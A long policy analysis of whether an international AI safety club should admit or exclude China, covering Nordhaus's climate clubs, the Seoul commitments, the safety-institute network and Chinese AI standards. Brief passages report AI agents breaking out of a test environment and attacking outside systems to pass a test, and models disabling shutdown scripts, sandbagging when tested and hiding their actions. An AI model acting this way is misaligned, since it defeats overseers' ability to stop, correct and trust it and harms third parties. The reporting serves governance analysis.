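# Admitting China to an international AI safety club, or building one against it

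## What an AI safety club is, and two ways of treating China

An AI safety club is a group of states that asks its members to meet safety rules for artificial intelligence and, in return, gives them a benefit outsiders do not get. Its purpose is to lower catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that misuse of AI, AI systems acting against their developers' intentions, or war over AI causes mass death or lasting loss of human control. The rules would mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

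China is the hard case, and proposals differ on how to treat it. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), treats the United States and China as the two states whose participation any AI agreement needs. Some other proposals would admit China once it met published safety conditions. Still others would use the club to keep advanced AI away from China, or at least to settle the rules before China had a say in them.

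### Why one country's rules are not enough

A regulator can order a developer on its own territory to test a model before release, but it has no such power over a developer abroad, whose model may reach the regulator's citizens on the day of its release.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes several ways harm from AI can cross borders. Many models are available online to users anywhere. Some are open-weight, which means the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone with the hardware can run and alter the model. Someone may copy a closed model without its owner's permission. A person could also use AI to design a biological or chemical agent in one country and release it in another. Building a frontier model takes a great deal of compute (computing power, mostly from specialised chips), but using one takes much less, so harm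 could start in many more places than the few that build the models.

Competition makes this worse. A state that slows its own developers to make AI safer may fall behind foreign rivals, and Trager and colleagues expected such pressure to lead firms and states to take greater risks. So a country that adopts strict rules at home gets only part of the protection it sought, and some of the benefit goes to foreigners who bore none of the burden.

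Economists call something a public good if everyone can have it and one person's use leaves no less for the rest. A common problem with public goods is that everyone would like someone else to provide them. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) applies the idea to AI safety, drawing lessons from climate, nuclear safety and health. It warns that shared responsibility must not excuse the leading developers and their governments from their own obligations.

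### Nordhaus's climate club

The best-known answer to that weakness is *Climate Clubs*, by the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2015). It starts from the fact that international law binds a state only with its consent. A country can therefore stay out of a climate treaty and still benefit from the emissions cuts that members pay for, which is called free-riding.

In his simplest model, each country picks its own carbon price, the charge on a ton of carbon dioxide, and counts only the damage it suffers itself. It picks a price of θγ, where γ is the damage one ton does to the whole world and θ is the country's share of world output. If γ is $25, a country with a tenth of world output would charge $2.50. The world average price, weighted by output, is γ times the sum of the squared shares. Ten equal countries would average 10 percent of the efficient price, which is γ. With the actual sizes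 of national economies, the figure is about 12 percent.

A voluntary treaty improves on this less than one might hope. Each new member raises the effort required of everyone, while a country that leaves still benefits from the others' emissions cuts. Nordhaus found that when countries are identical, only groups of two or three are stable.

Nordhaus's remedy was to use a penalty from outside climate policy, a tariff. Members would agree on a minimum carbon price, say $25 a ton, and put one flat tariff, perhaps 2 percent, on all imports from non-members. A country would then have to either join and pay the dues or stay out and face the tariff. In his simulations, small tariffs could hold a large club together as long as the carbon price stayed modest. He listed four conditions for a club to succeed: there is something worth sharing, each member gains after paying its dues, members can exclude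 or penalise outsiders at low cost to themselves, and no member wants to leave.

Nordhaus's scheme seems to carry over least well to AI in its assumption that members lose little by excluding others. His tariff benefits the countries that levy it, whereas a ban on chip sales loses the seller a customer and gives the excluded state a reason to build its own chips. Partial membership may also achieve less. Climate damage grows with each ton emitted, so a club with half the world's emissions can prevent a fair share of it. But a single developer might be enough to cause an AI catastrophe, so a club that covered nine of the ten leading laboratories could leave most of the danger in place if the tenth was the reckless one.

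On the other hand, few states develop frontier AI, and according to the theory, cooperation is most likely to last in small groups. Nordhaus thought the 2014 climate agreement between the United States and China might be an example, since in a pair either country does worse by dropping out. This reasoning is weaker for AI, because the state that drops out may win a race.

### What a club could offer

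A club benefit is something members get and can refuse to outsiders. For AI, the candidates include chips, market access, the results of safety tests and a vote on the rules. Chips are the most concrete. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a draft treaty article with commentary, would let parties sell AI chips and chip-making equipment only to one another. Members would also accept monitoring of the chips. In exchange, they would get a second benefit, which is that they could make and own chips without provoking a protective response from other states.

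A club could also use market access to attract members. The European Union's AI Act already keeps non-compliant AI systems out of the EU market, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that a similar agreement between leading AI states such as the United States and China would give everyone else a powerful incentive to sign. This is plausible for middle powers, the other states whose markets, minerals, chips or votes matter to an agreement. It is less convincing as a reason for the United States or China to join, since each has an enormous market of its own.

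### Three designs

**Conditional admission** lets any state join, China included, once it meets published safety conditions. Trager and colleagues worked out one version in detail, in which an International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions rather than companies. It would check whether a state had adopted the agreed rules and could enforce them. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to export chips to those states. The organisation might make those bans a condition of certification, so a member that wanted to relax them for an outsider would first have to persuade the other members.

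Aviation already works in a similar way. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines if that country falls short of international safety standards. China recognises foreign flight-crew licences only if they were issued under requirements that meet the same standards. So neither government objects to the principle. However, aviation does not determine who leads the world in a military technology, and Trager and colleagues' scheme excludes AI built for military and intelligence purposes.

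**A denial club** is a group whose members agree to keep capability from a named or implied rival, whatever that rival's safety record. Its usual tools are export controls, which are laws that forbid the sale of listed goods to listed destinations or require a licence for it. The United States already restricts chip sales to China. A broader American rule was due to take effect in May 2025, although the Trump administration had signalled that it would repeal it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the rule sorted countries into three groups: close allies, which faced almost no restrictions; states under arms embargo, such as China and Russia; and most of the world in between. A single government wrote the rule, so it was not a club, but a denial club would sort countries in much the same way.

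In **an allies-first design**, allied states secure a lead and set the rules, then bargain with China. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) argues that the United States and its democratic allies can lead in AI and use that position to advance global security and prosperity. O'Keefe modeled the proposal on Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, in which the United States used its lead in nuclear technology to make commitments about peaceful uses and risks. Whether an allies-first design is closer to conditional admission or to denial depends on what happens after the allies secure their lead, which a proposal can easily leave vague.

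The most important difference between the two approaches is whether membership depends on a state's conduct or its political alignment. A practical test is whether a state could change its status by changing how it develops AI. If China adopted every rule on the list and let inspectors confirm it, a club with conditional admission would let it in. A denial club would still exclude it, because the members object to who China is and what it might do with the capability. The same chip ban can serve either purpose, so a club's tools don't show which kind it is. Calling admission "conditional" doesn't show this either, since a club could require a form of democratic government that China's political system cannot meet, which would make membership depend on political alignment.

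Existing bodies offer few examples of admission by safety conduct. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen AI governance bodies and documents by how they admit members. Four screen for shared values, four are open to any state, three are regional, three are listed simply as clubs, and one selects by capability. The scheme has no category for safety conduct, so it could hardly have identified such a body, but none of the fifteen looks like an obvious fit for one. The closest is the EU AI Act, which sets conditions on the AI systems that companies sell, whereas a safety club would judge states.

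### When a state would join

Nordhaus's choice between dues and tariffs gives a rule for joining. A state joins if the benefit of membership minus the burden of meeting the conditions is greater than what it gets outside. The numbers below are invented, have no units, and only illustrate the rule.

| Case | Benefit | Cost of conditions | Penalty | Result inside | Result outside | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
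| Large benefit | 10 | 6 | none | 4 | 0 | joins |
| Small benefit | 3 | 6 | none | −3 | 0 | stays out |
| Small benefit, penalty ends on joining | 3 | 6 | 4 | −3 | −4 | joins |
| Small benefit, penalty continues after joining | 3 | 6 | 4 | −7 | −4 | stays out |

A club with little to offer can still attract members by penalizing states that stay out, as the climate club does. But the penalty gives a state a reason to join only if joining ends it. If a state would gain 3 and give up 6 by joining, a penalty of 4 that applies only to outsiders makes joining the better choice. If the penalty continues after the state joins, the state loses 4 either way and is better off staying out. Raising the penalty to 40 would not change that.

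A permanent chip ban could still slow a rival down, which may be what the governments behind it want, but they should not expect it to improve the rival's safety rules.

In practice, the outsider will often be unsure whether the penalty would end, because it has to guess whether members will keep their word. With the same invented numbers, joining is worthwhile only if the outsider thinks the chance that the penalty ends is more than three in four. A government that suspects the conditions are a pretext will put the chance well below that and reject even an honest offer.

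The rule leaves out ideology and short-sightedness, which Nordhaus set aside by assuming that countries maximise their economic welfare. It also leaves out rivalry over AI, which may lead a government to see a benefit to its own country as a loss if its rival benefits more. The "cost of conditions" could include having foreign inspectors near military secrets, which is hard to put a number on.

### Two tests for any design

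An AI safety club has to be feasible, and it has to lower catastrophic risk. These requirements conflict often enough that it helps to judge a club on each one separately.

The risk test covers four things: how much frontier development the design reaches, how strict its rules are, whether anyone can detect a breach, and whether it speeds up or slows a race. Detecting a breach depends on verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. A club can do well on one of the four and badly on another. Strict rules would be close to useless if they applied only to friendly states with no frontier developers, and a treaty covering every laboratory on Earth wouldn't be worth much more if nobody could check compliance. The effect on a race is the hardest to judge in advance, because a lead may give the leader room to be careful or may frighten the other side into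 hurrying.

The acceptance test is whether countries would sign and stay, and it applies to Washington as much as to Beijing. Strict terms can keep countries out. *The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements* (Bourany, 2025) found that some countries would refuse a high carbon tax whatever tariff they faced. Trager and colleagues noted that powerful states may stay away unless they get extra influence, through weighted votes or permanent seats, while weaker states resent being shut out of decisions that affect them. They also warned that a state might use a monitoring body to learn its rivals' technical secrets, as some apparently did with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear programmes.

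Getting members to stay in a club is a separate problem from getting them to sign. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) presents a simple model in which two sides can race, keep an agreement, or break it and restart the race. In that model, stability depends most on how much the first side to break away improves its chance of winning. If a few months' head start would decide the race, almost no club benefit is large enough to keep a member who thinks it can get one. But the more the agreement's design lowers the chance of catastrophe, the more of its own security a defector gives up by restarting the race.

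## Chinese firms in the Seoul commitments, and China's absence from the safety institutes' network

Governments tried early versions of both approaches at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. A Chinese company signed the summit's voluntary safety commitments alongside American, European and Gulf companies. Ten countries and the European Union also signed an agreement to cooperate on AI safety science, which led to a network of government AI safety institutes that China did not join.

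Chinese firms joined the Seoul commitments, but China was absent from the safety institutes' network, so the two are a useful trial run for admitting China to a safety club or leaving it out. Neither was quite a club, because companies that signed the commitments got no benefit that other companies couldn't also have, and the network was mainly for joint research rather than for setting rules.

### What the companies promised

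The UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies had signed, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. The text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), centres on a procedure for deciding when a model is too dangerous.

Under the Seoul commitments, a company first assesses what a model could do and how people might misuse it. It then sets thresholds, the levels of severe risk it would consider intolerable unless reduced. It must explain how it will keep risk below those levels and what it will do if a model reaches one. It may continue developing or deploying the model only if it judges that the risk remaining after safeguards is below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model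 or system at all".

Suppose a company decides it would be intolerable for a model to guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. If tests show that its model can do this, the company could add filters and test again. If the filters keep failing, the company has promised not to release the model.

Each company also promised to publish a safety framework setting all this out before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

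The text gives companies wide discretion. Each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed one. It can change its approach later if it explains why in public, and it can withhold commercially sensitive details. The text names no body to check compliance and sets no penalty for a breach. It also defines frontier AI as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company a few months behind the leaders could argue that the promises don't apply to its models. That loophole would help most Chinese developers, which have tended to trail the American leaders.

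### Which signatories published a framework

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the commitments at the Seoul summit, according to the Carnegie Endowment. On 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit, the UK government added more signatories, which MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified as the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI, along with Nvidia and Magic. This brought the total to twenty, three of them Chinese. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's best-known developers, had not signed by June 2026.

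None of the three Chinese signatories appears to have published the framework it promised. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, included eleven published frameworks in March 2025, shortly after the deadline. By December, METR had added Nvidia's, making twelve. The eight signatories without one included the three Chinese companies, but also France's Mistral, the American company Inflection and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

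Twelve of the seventeen signatories from outside China had published, compared with none of the three from China. If the eight that hadn't published were chosen at random from the twenty, there would be about a 5 percent chance of all three Chinese companies being among them. This suggests a real difference, but three companies are too few to prove much, and MiniMax and 01.AI differ from Google or Amazon in size as well as nationality.

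Sources disagree about whether Zhipu has published its framework. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, listed the framework as published, with implementation in progress. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, lists it as unpublished. The institute relies partly on companies' own survey answers, which may explain the earlier entry. The later entry is probably right, because METR's December list agrees with it. For MiniMax and 01.AI, which the index doesn't grade, METR's list is the latest evidence.

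In its 2025 survey, the institute also asked companies whether they had a plan for keeping artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human-level abilities in every area) under control. Zhipu replied that it had an internal plan but preferred not to release it because its models had not yet reached that level. This is a strange reason, since outsiders would need to see the plan before the company built such a system.

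Western companies did better at publishing frameworks than at sticking to them. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Such a pause might have lost them customers, while publishing a framework carried little risk. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do, an exception the Seoul text does not contain. Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, turning commitments it had made unilaterally into recommendations for the whole industry.

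A company can also take precautions without a published framework. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI news item, Z.ai tested its GLM-5.3 model for safety before releasing the weights because the model had become better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to do roughly this. But without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell what test result would have stopped the release.

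### The commitments Chinese companies made at home

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed a separate set of promises through China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which is part of CAICT, a state-linked research institute. Far more of the Chinese industry took part than at Seoul. The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu and 01.AI.

The Carnegie Endowment saw strong similarities between the two texts. In both, companies promise to have experts attack models in search of weaknesses (red-teaming), to be open about what models can and can't do, and to make someone in the company responsible for safety. But the overlap is mostly procedural. The English text in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lacks the parts of the Seoul commitments that would be hardest for a company to keep.

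| | Seoul commitments | Chinese alliance's commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on risk | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with specific examples | "Realistic safety risk baselines", with no further explanation |
| If safeguards fail | No development or deployment | No equivalent promise |
| Publication | A safety framework by the Paris summit | Disclosure of safety measures, with no set document or date |
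| Main subject | Severe risks from frontier models | Model testing, data security, infrastructure and research on newer risks |

The Chinese text goes further in one respect by asking companies to adopt safety measures for open-source releases, which the Seoul text doesn't specifically mention. This matters because a developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

The companies renewed their promises in July 2025 and added slightly more on frontier risks and international cooperation. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that DeepSeek was missing from the second round. Both rounds were voluntary, unlike the Chinese government's rules for AI.

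### How the network formed without China

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that works on the risks of advanced AI, often by testing models. Britain and the United States announced the first two at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. China sent a delegation led by a vice minister and signed the summit's declaration, in which the signatories promised to support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on frontier AI safety.

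China did not join the network of safety institutes that followed. The signatories of the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Chinese representatives came to Seoul, but China did not sign. When the network first met, in San Francisco that November, its ten members were the signatories except Germany and Italy, plus Kenya. Individual Chinese experts joined parts of the meeting.

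DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) collected three explanations that observers offered privately for China's absence from the network. China may have been too slow to create an institute. The organisers may have wanted only "like-minded" partners. Or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited.

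The first explanation has some support. *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, by Elmgren and Guest, described a contest within China over who would run such a body. Beijing and Shanghai had each set up a local version, and the one in Beijing shortened its name to "Beijing-AISI" and hosted Britain's institute for a meeting in October 2024. But the lack of an institute can't fully explain why China received no invitation. Kenya and Australia had none either, and both were invited, even though Kenya hadn't signed the Seoul statement.

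This makes the organisers' preference the most likely main cause, especially as some American officials had reportedly opposed inviting China to Bletchley. That is still an inference, and DigiChina considered the real story unclear. The explanations may also have reinforced one another. If Beijing expected a snub, it had less reason to create an institute, and without one, the organisers had an easy excuse for leaving China out.

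### CnAISDA

China presented its counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), at the Paris summit in February 2025. CnAISDA hosted an official side event there (Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, 2025). Its Chinese name means "network", which is a better description because it joins eight existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, Peking University, CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

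The people behind it are prominent and seem worried about catastrophic risk. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that humans would be "eliminated" if they did nothing about AI. Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, argued in Paris that AI safety governance should rise above geopolitical interference, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025).

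CnAISDA does little testing, however. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, concluded after dozens of interviews that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad. They thought the government backed it mostly to gain a part in global discussions. In an article for AI Frontiers that October, they reported that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff or budget, although an official of China's main economic planning agency had confirmed that the government supported it.

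Some of its members do test models. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, published a framework for managing frontier risks, along with an analysis of the risks from Chinese and foreign models. AI Frontiers considered this a significant step but judged such work far less mature in China than in the United States and Britain.

CnAISDA removed the most obvious obstacle to China joining the network, but China does not seem to have joined. DigiChina expected opposition to continue. Eight months after CnAISDA launched, AI Frontiers covered its international work at length without mentioning a role in the network, and there has been no clear public sign of one since.

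Observer status would be a middle course, letting Chinese experts attend and perhaps join some tests without seeing everything. The San Francisco meeting came close to this informally. Scientists also have channels outside the network. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists a steering committee that included Yao, Xue and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's Zhou Bowen, along with Western scientists and a member of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. All took part as individuals, so none could commit a government.

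### What a company's signature is worth

Signing the Seoul commitments is a fairly weak guide to how a company behaves. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, Z.ai, which signed, scored 0.88 on a scale that runs to 4.3, and Alibaba, which didn't, scored 0.87. The institute attributed both ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own leadership on safety. The companies that failed include Mistral and xAI, which signed, and DeepSeek, which didn't.

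Beijing's absence from the commitments is a weak explanation for the gap between Chinese and Western signatories, because the commitments didn't bind Washington either, and no government promised to make its companies comply. Laws probably explain part of the gap. The Future of Life Institute noted that five American developers published or updated fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines in the United States and the EU approached. But laws can't explain all of it, since Mistral is based in the EU and still has no framework.

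A government can compel an AI company to act. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model within days of its release, citing national security. The Seoul text gave nobody comparable power to make Zhipu publish its framework, and it gave other signatories and foreign governments no recourse beyond complaining.

Signing the Seoul commitments may still help identify companies that are willing to talk. Z.ai, which signed, was the only Chinese company to answer the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey. Its chief executive also signed a public statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. No other company in the index had a leader who signed that statement. But Z.ai may have signed at Seoul because it was already more open than its peers, in which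 case signing changed little.

The reason some Western companies gave for their retreat matters more for the design of a club. Anthropic and OpenAI said in 2026 that they supported having the option to slow or pause frontier development, but would do so only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. Companies can't arrange this on their own, and competition law might hinder them if they tried. Governments on both sides would need to enforce such a promise.

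### What the network lost and protected

Meeting without China probably made it easier for members to speak freely. The American and British institutes test models for dangerous abilities in biology and hacking, and a detailed account of a test could show someone how to elicit those abilities. Developers might also have shared less with the institutes if they thought the results would reach Beijing. There were some grounds for this worry, since one of CnAISDA's members, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has an arm that serves the military industry. In March 2025 the United States put another member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with it or transferring technology to it.

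Exclusion did not keep the institutes' methods from China, though. The Shanghai AI Laboratory ran its 2025 evaluations on Inspect, software developed by Britain's institute. Members could also still examine Chinese models. The US institute, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran its own tests of the capabilities, security and safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, as CAISI's report on the model describes. Such testing works well for models whose weights are public, but it is no help with a model that a Chinese company keeps to itself, or one still in training, when a warning would be most useful.

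The larger loss may have been leverage. China wanted a place in these discussions enough to assemble a national body suited to attending them. The network's members could have offered that place in return for something specific, such as independent tests of Chinese frontier models before release. Instead, they seem never to have published conditions that China could meet.

It is uncertain whether a better offer would have worked. Singer and colleagues found that China's leaders cared more about economic growth than about frontier safety, and mandatory testing could have slowed the companies they were counting on. A seat in a research network may have been too small a benefit to justify the slowdown. The members could have found out at little risk by starting with joint tests of open-weight models, which both sides could already download.

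## China's domestic AI safety standards as a condition of membership

A club that admits states based on their safety conduct has to look at national law, because its members are governments rather than companies. China already requires companies to have a filing accepted by a regulator before they launch a public chatbot, which is more than most countries do. But the regulator mainly checks what the chatbot tells its users. Chinese bodies have written a good deal about catastrophic risk since 2024, but almost none of it is binding.

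### Who makes the rules, and which ones bind

The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which supervised online content long before it took on AI. In 2023 it and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. A company must carry out a security assessment and register with the CAC if its public service could shape opinion or mobilise people, and nearly any general chatbot meets that test.

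TC260, the national committee that drafts cybersecurity standards, set out the assessment in a 2024 technical document that lists 31 risks. Eight concern breaches of "core socialist values", such as incitement to subvert the state. Most of the others concern discrimination, unfair business practices and the rights of individuals. Companies need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it should not answer.

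TC260 addresses catastrophic risk in a single sentence outside the list. There it tells companies to be careful with models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and to watch for models that help with malware or with biological and chemical weapons. TC260 attached no test to this sentence, so a company could pass the assessment without measuring how much its model would help someone make a pathogen.

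In 2025 China turned the document into a national standard. Its code is GB/T, which marks a recommended standard, rather than GB, which marks a mandatory one. But regulators rely on it when they review registrations, so a company that ignores it takes some risk. One mandatory AI standard already in force covers the labelling of AI-generated content.

Companies help write the standards. TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), a draft practice guide on the safe use of AI, lists Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi and Ant Group among its drafters, alongside state testing centres and two state banks.

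The larger problem for a club is that the Interim Measures cover only services offered to the public inside China. They don't apply to a developer that only uses a model internally or offers it only abroad. Yet a model can do harm before release. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* describes how more than 1,200 AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) broke out of an American developer's test environment and attacked outside systems to pass a test. Had this happened in a Chinese laboratory, the registration rules would not have required anyone to assess the agents beforehand.

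### TC260's framework, from 1.0 to 3.0

TC260 covers catastrophic risk at more length in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it has published every September since 2024. The framework is guidance and carries no penalties.

Version 1.0 already included the main worries. It listed a future risk that AI would acquire resources on its own, replicate itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. On misuse, it listed the risks that AI would make it much easier for non-experts to design and obtain nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and that people would use it to build cyber weapons. These were short entries in a long list, and most of the countermeasures addressed more ordinary problems.

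In version 2.0, TC260 made preventing loss of control one of the framework's guiding principles. It also described how models could enable biological misuse, since they learn basic weapons science during training and can retrieve more on request, and so might give extremists knowledge that existing controls keep from them. It kept the concern that AI lowers the skill needed for a cyberattack. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists the main changes as a finer classification of risks and new principles for grading them.

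Earlier versions treated loss of control only as a forecast, but TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites reports of models that altered or disabled a shutdown script after a user told them to stop. In other reports, models recognised that they were being tested and deliberately did worse or hid what they had done, or broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores. TC260 concludes that such behaviour calls into question whether humans can interrupt a model and whether safety tests can be trusted. In the preface, it also asks whether the pace of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, might escape human control.

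Version 3.0 has a separate heading for cyberattacks. TC260 warned that an attacker could now run a complex attack by giving instructions in ordinary language, and that an agent with a legitimate task might attack something that blocked it without being told to.

The treatment of biology seems to have changed less. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary that compares the three versions, found that 3.0 includes every catastrophic risk American policymakers discuss, but that the biggest structural change concerns agents and robots. Under an appendix on agents, an operator gives each agent an identity and the fewest permissions it needs, has a human approve risky actions, and cancels the agent's credentials when retiring it.

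According to OhmyNews, the framework shapes national standards, which shape industry rules and then company practice. This process has begun for AI agents. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*, which draws on Reuters, reports that in May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk. The policy calls on developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety.

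### The Shanghai framework and its tests

The 2025 framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI goes further than TC260 in specifying when a developer should stop. It defines red lines as unacceptable outcomes, such as a model giving decisive help with a biological attack, and yellow lines as early warnings. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone and can be deployed with ordinary precautions. In the yellow zone, it needs stronger safeguards and special authorisation. In the red zone, the developer restricts its deployment or development.

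The laboratory tested Chinese and foreign models against these lines in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber offence. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. Concordia AI ran the biology and chemistry tests, where the researchers could not rule out that most models were also in the yellow zone. The results describe models from mid-2025, so they are little guide to current ones. The laboratory added 17 harder cyberattack scenarios in a 2026 update under the same title. Version 2.0 of the framework followed in July 2026.

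Many of its yellow-zone safeguards, such as checking who users are, filtering their requests and cutting off abusers, assume that the developer still controls the model. A developer that publishes the weights, as leading Chinese developers do, can do none of this. Concordia AI and Z.ai tried to fill the gap with a companion document, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which advises developers to attack their own model before release. They would fine-tune it to strip out its safeguards, measure the most dangerous thing it can then do, and compare the result with what people can already get elsewhere. The standard for release should be stricter than for a closed model, since ordinary safety training rarely survives such an attack. Researchers have defeated some of the best methods for removing dangerous knowledge by retraining a model on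 as few as ten unrelated examples.

If a model crosses a red line, the developer suspends its release. The developer can release a model in the yellow zone in stages, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Z.ai gave access first to vetted security partners, then to other users, and released the weights last.

This is closer to the framework Z.ai promised at Seoul than anything the company had published before, but it is still advice to developers in general and does not commit Z.ai to holding back any particular model. The thresholds also depend on overall judgement. Developers weigh the setting where people will use the model, who might misuse it and what it can do against how well society could absorb the harm, and two honest developers could easily disagree. Tse and colleagues left loss of control off their list of risks that open release makes worse because they saw no substantial evidence for including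 it. That is debatable, since nobody can recall or shut down every copy of an open-weight model.

### Five conditions, applied to both countries

A club could require five things of each applicant: tests for dangerous capabilities before release, thresholds that stop deployment, independent audits, incident reporting, and protection of model weights against theft. The table compares China's rules with these conditions and includes US federal law because the United States would probably host the club.

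| Condition | Chinese rule | Does it bind? | Gap | US federal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests before release | Security assessment of public services; Shanghai framework's tests | The assessment does; the Shanghai tests don't | No required test for biological, cyber or control risks | Voluntary guidance and testing |
| Thresholds that stop deployment | Registration before launch; red lines in the Shanghai framework | Registration does; the red lines don't | No official threshold for a dangerous capability | No threshold; government has suspended one model by order |
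| Independent audit | Regulator's review at registration; third-party checks under TC260's framework | The review does; the third-party checks don't | No required auditor independent of both company and state | No requirement |
| Incident reporting | Serious cybersecurity incidents, since November 2025 | Yes | No clear duty to report a dangerous test result or a near miss that harmed nobody | No duty specific to frontier AI |
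| Security of model weights | General cybersecurity law; TC260 lists theft of weights as a risk | The law does; the framework doesn't | No security level set for frontier models | No general standard for frontier developers |

China would fail all five requirements if the club read them strictly, although it has a binding rule close to each one. The United States would also fail all five, and it has fewer such rules to build on. The risk management framework from its standards agency, NIST, is voluntary, as National Law Review notes. The White House published a policy framework for AI in March 2026, but *The White House Releases A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Yao and Lin, 2026) reported that turning it into legislation was still the next step. California requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, which helps in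 practice. But a state can't commit the country to a treaty, and the White House framework was partly a response to state laws that the administration considered a burden.

Few other states would do much better on some of these conditions. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), led by Zeng Yi of Renmin University of China and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, assessed 24 countries using public information. Fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

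A club that demanded all five on the first day would therefore exclude almost everyone, including its founders. If it exempted its founders but not China, it would be hard to distinguish from a denial club. The obvious solution is to give everyone the same deadline. China might even find the deadline easier to meet, at least on paper, because it already has a checkpoint before public launch and could add tests for biological and cyber capabilities by changing a standard. The United States would have to create the checkpoint, probably through Congress.

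China would find it harder to cover internal use and models released only abroad, because a standard can't extend the Interim Measures beyond services offered to the public in China. Audits might be harder still. Anthropic has advocated putting independent monitors inside AI companies, but China has not proposed this. Outlook India describes a Chinese system of duties on developers, state-backed standards and outside testing. Other members would hardly consider a testing body that answers to the Chinese state independent, even if it is separate from the company. A treaty would have to settle the technical question of how foreigners could check a laboratory without learning its secrets.

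China's preference for open weights also makes the fifth condition odd, because protecting weights from theft achieves little if the developer publishes them a month later. A club would have to decide which models members may publish at all. A rule strict enough to matter would restrict Chinese developers more than American ones, since the leading American companies mostly keep their weights closed.

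### How seriously Beijing takes catastrophic risk

A gap in the rules matters less if the government means to close it, and observers disagree about whether Beijing does.

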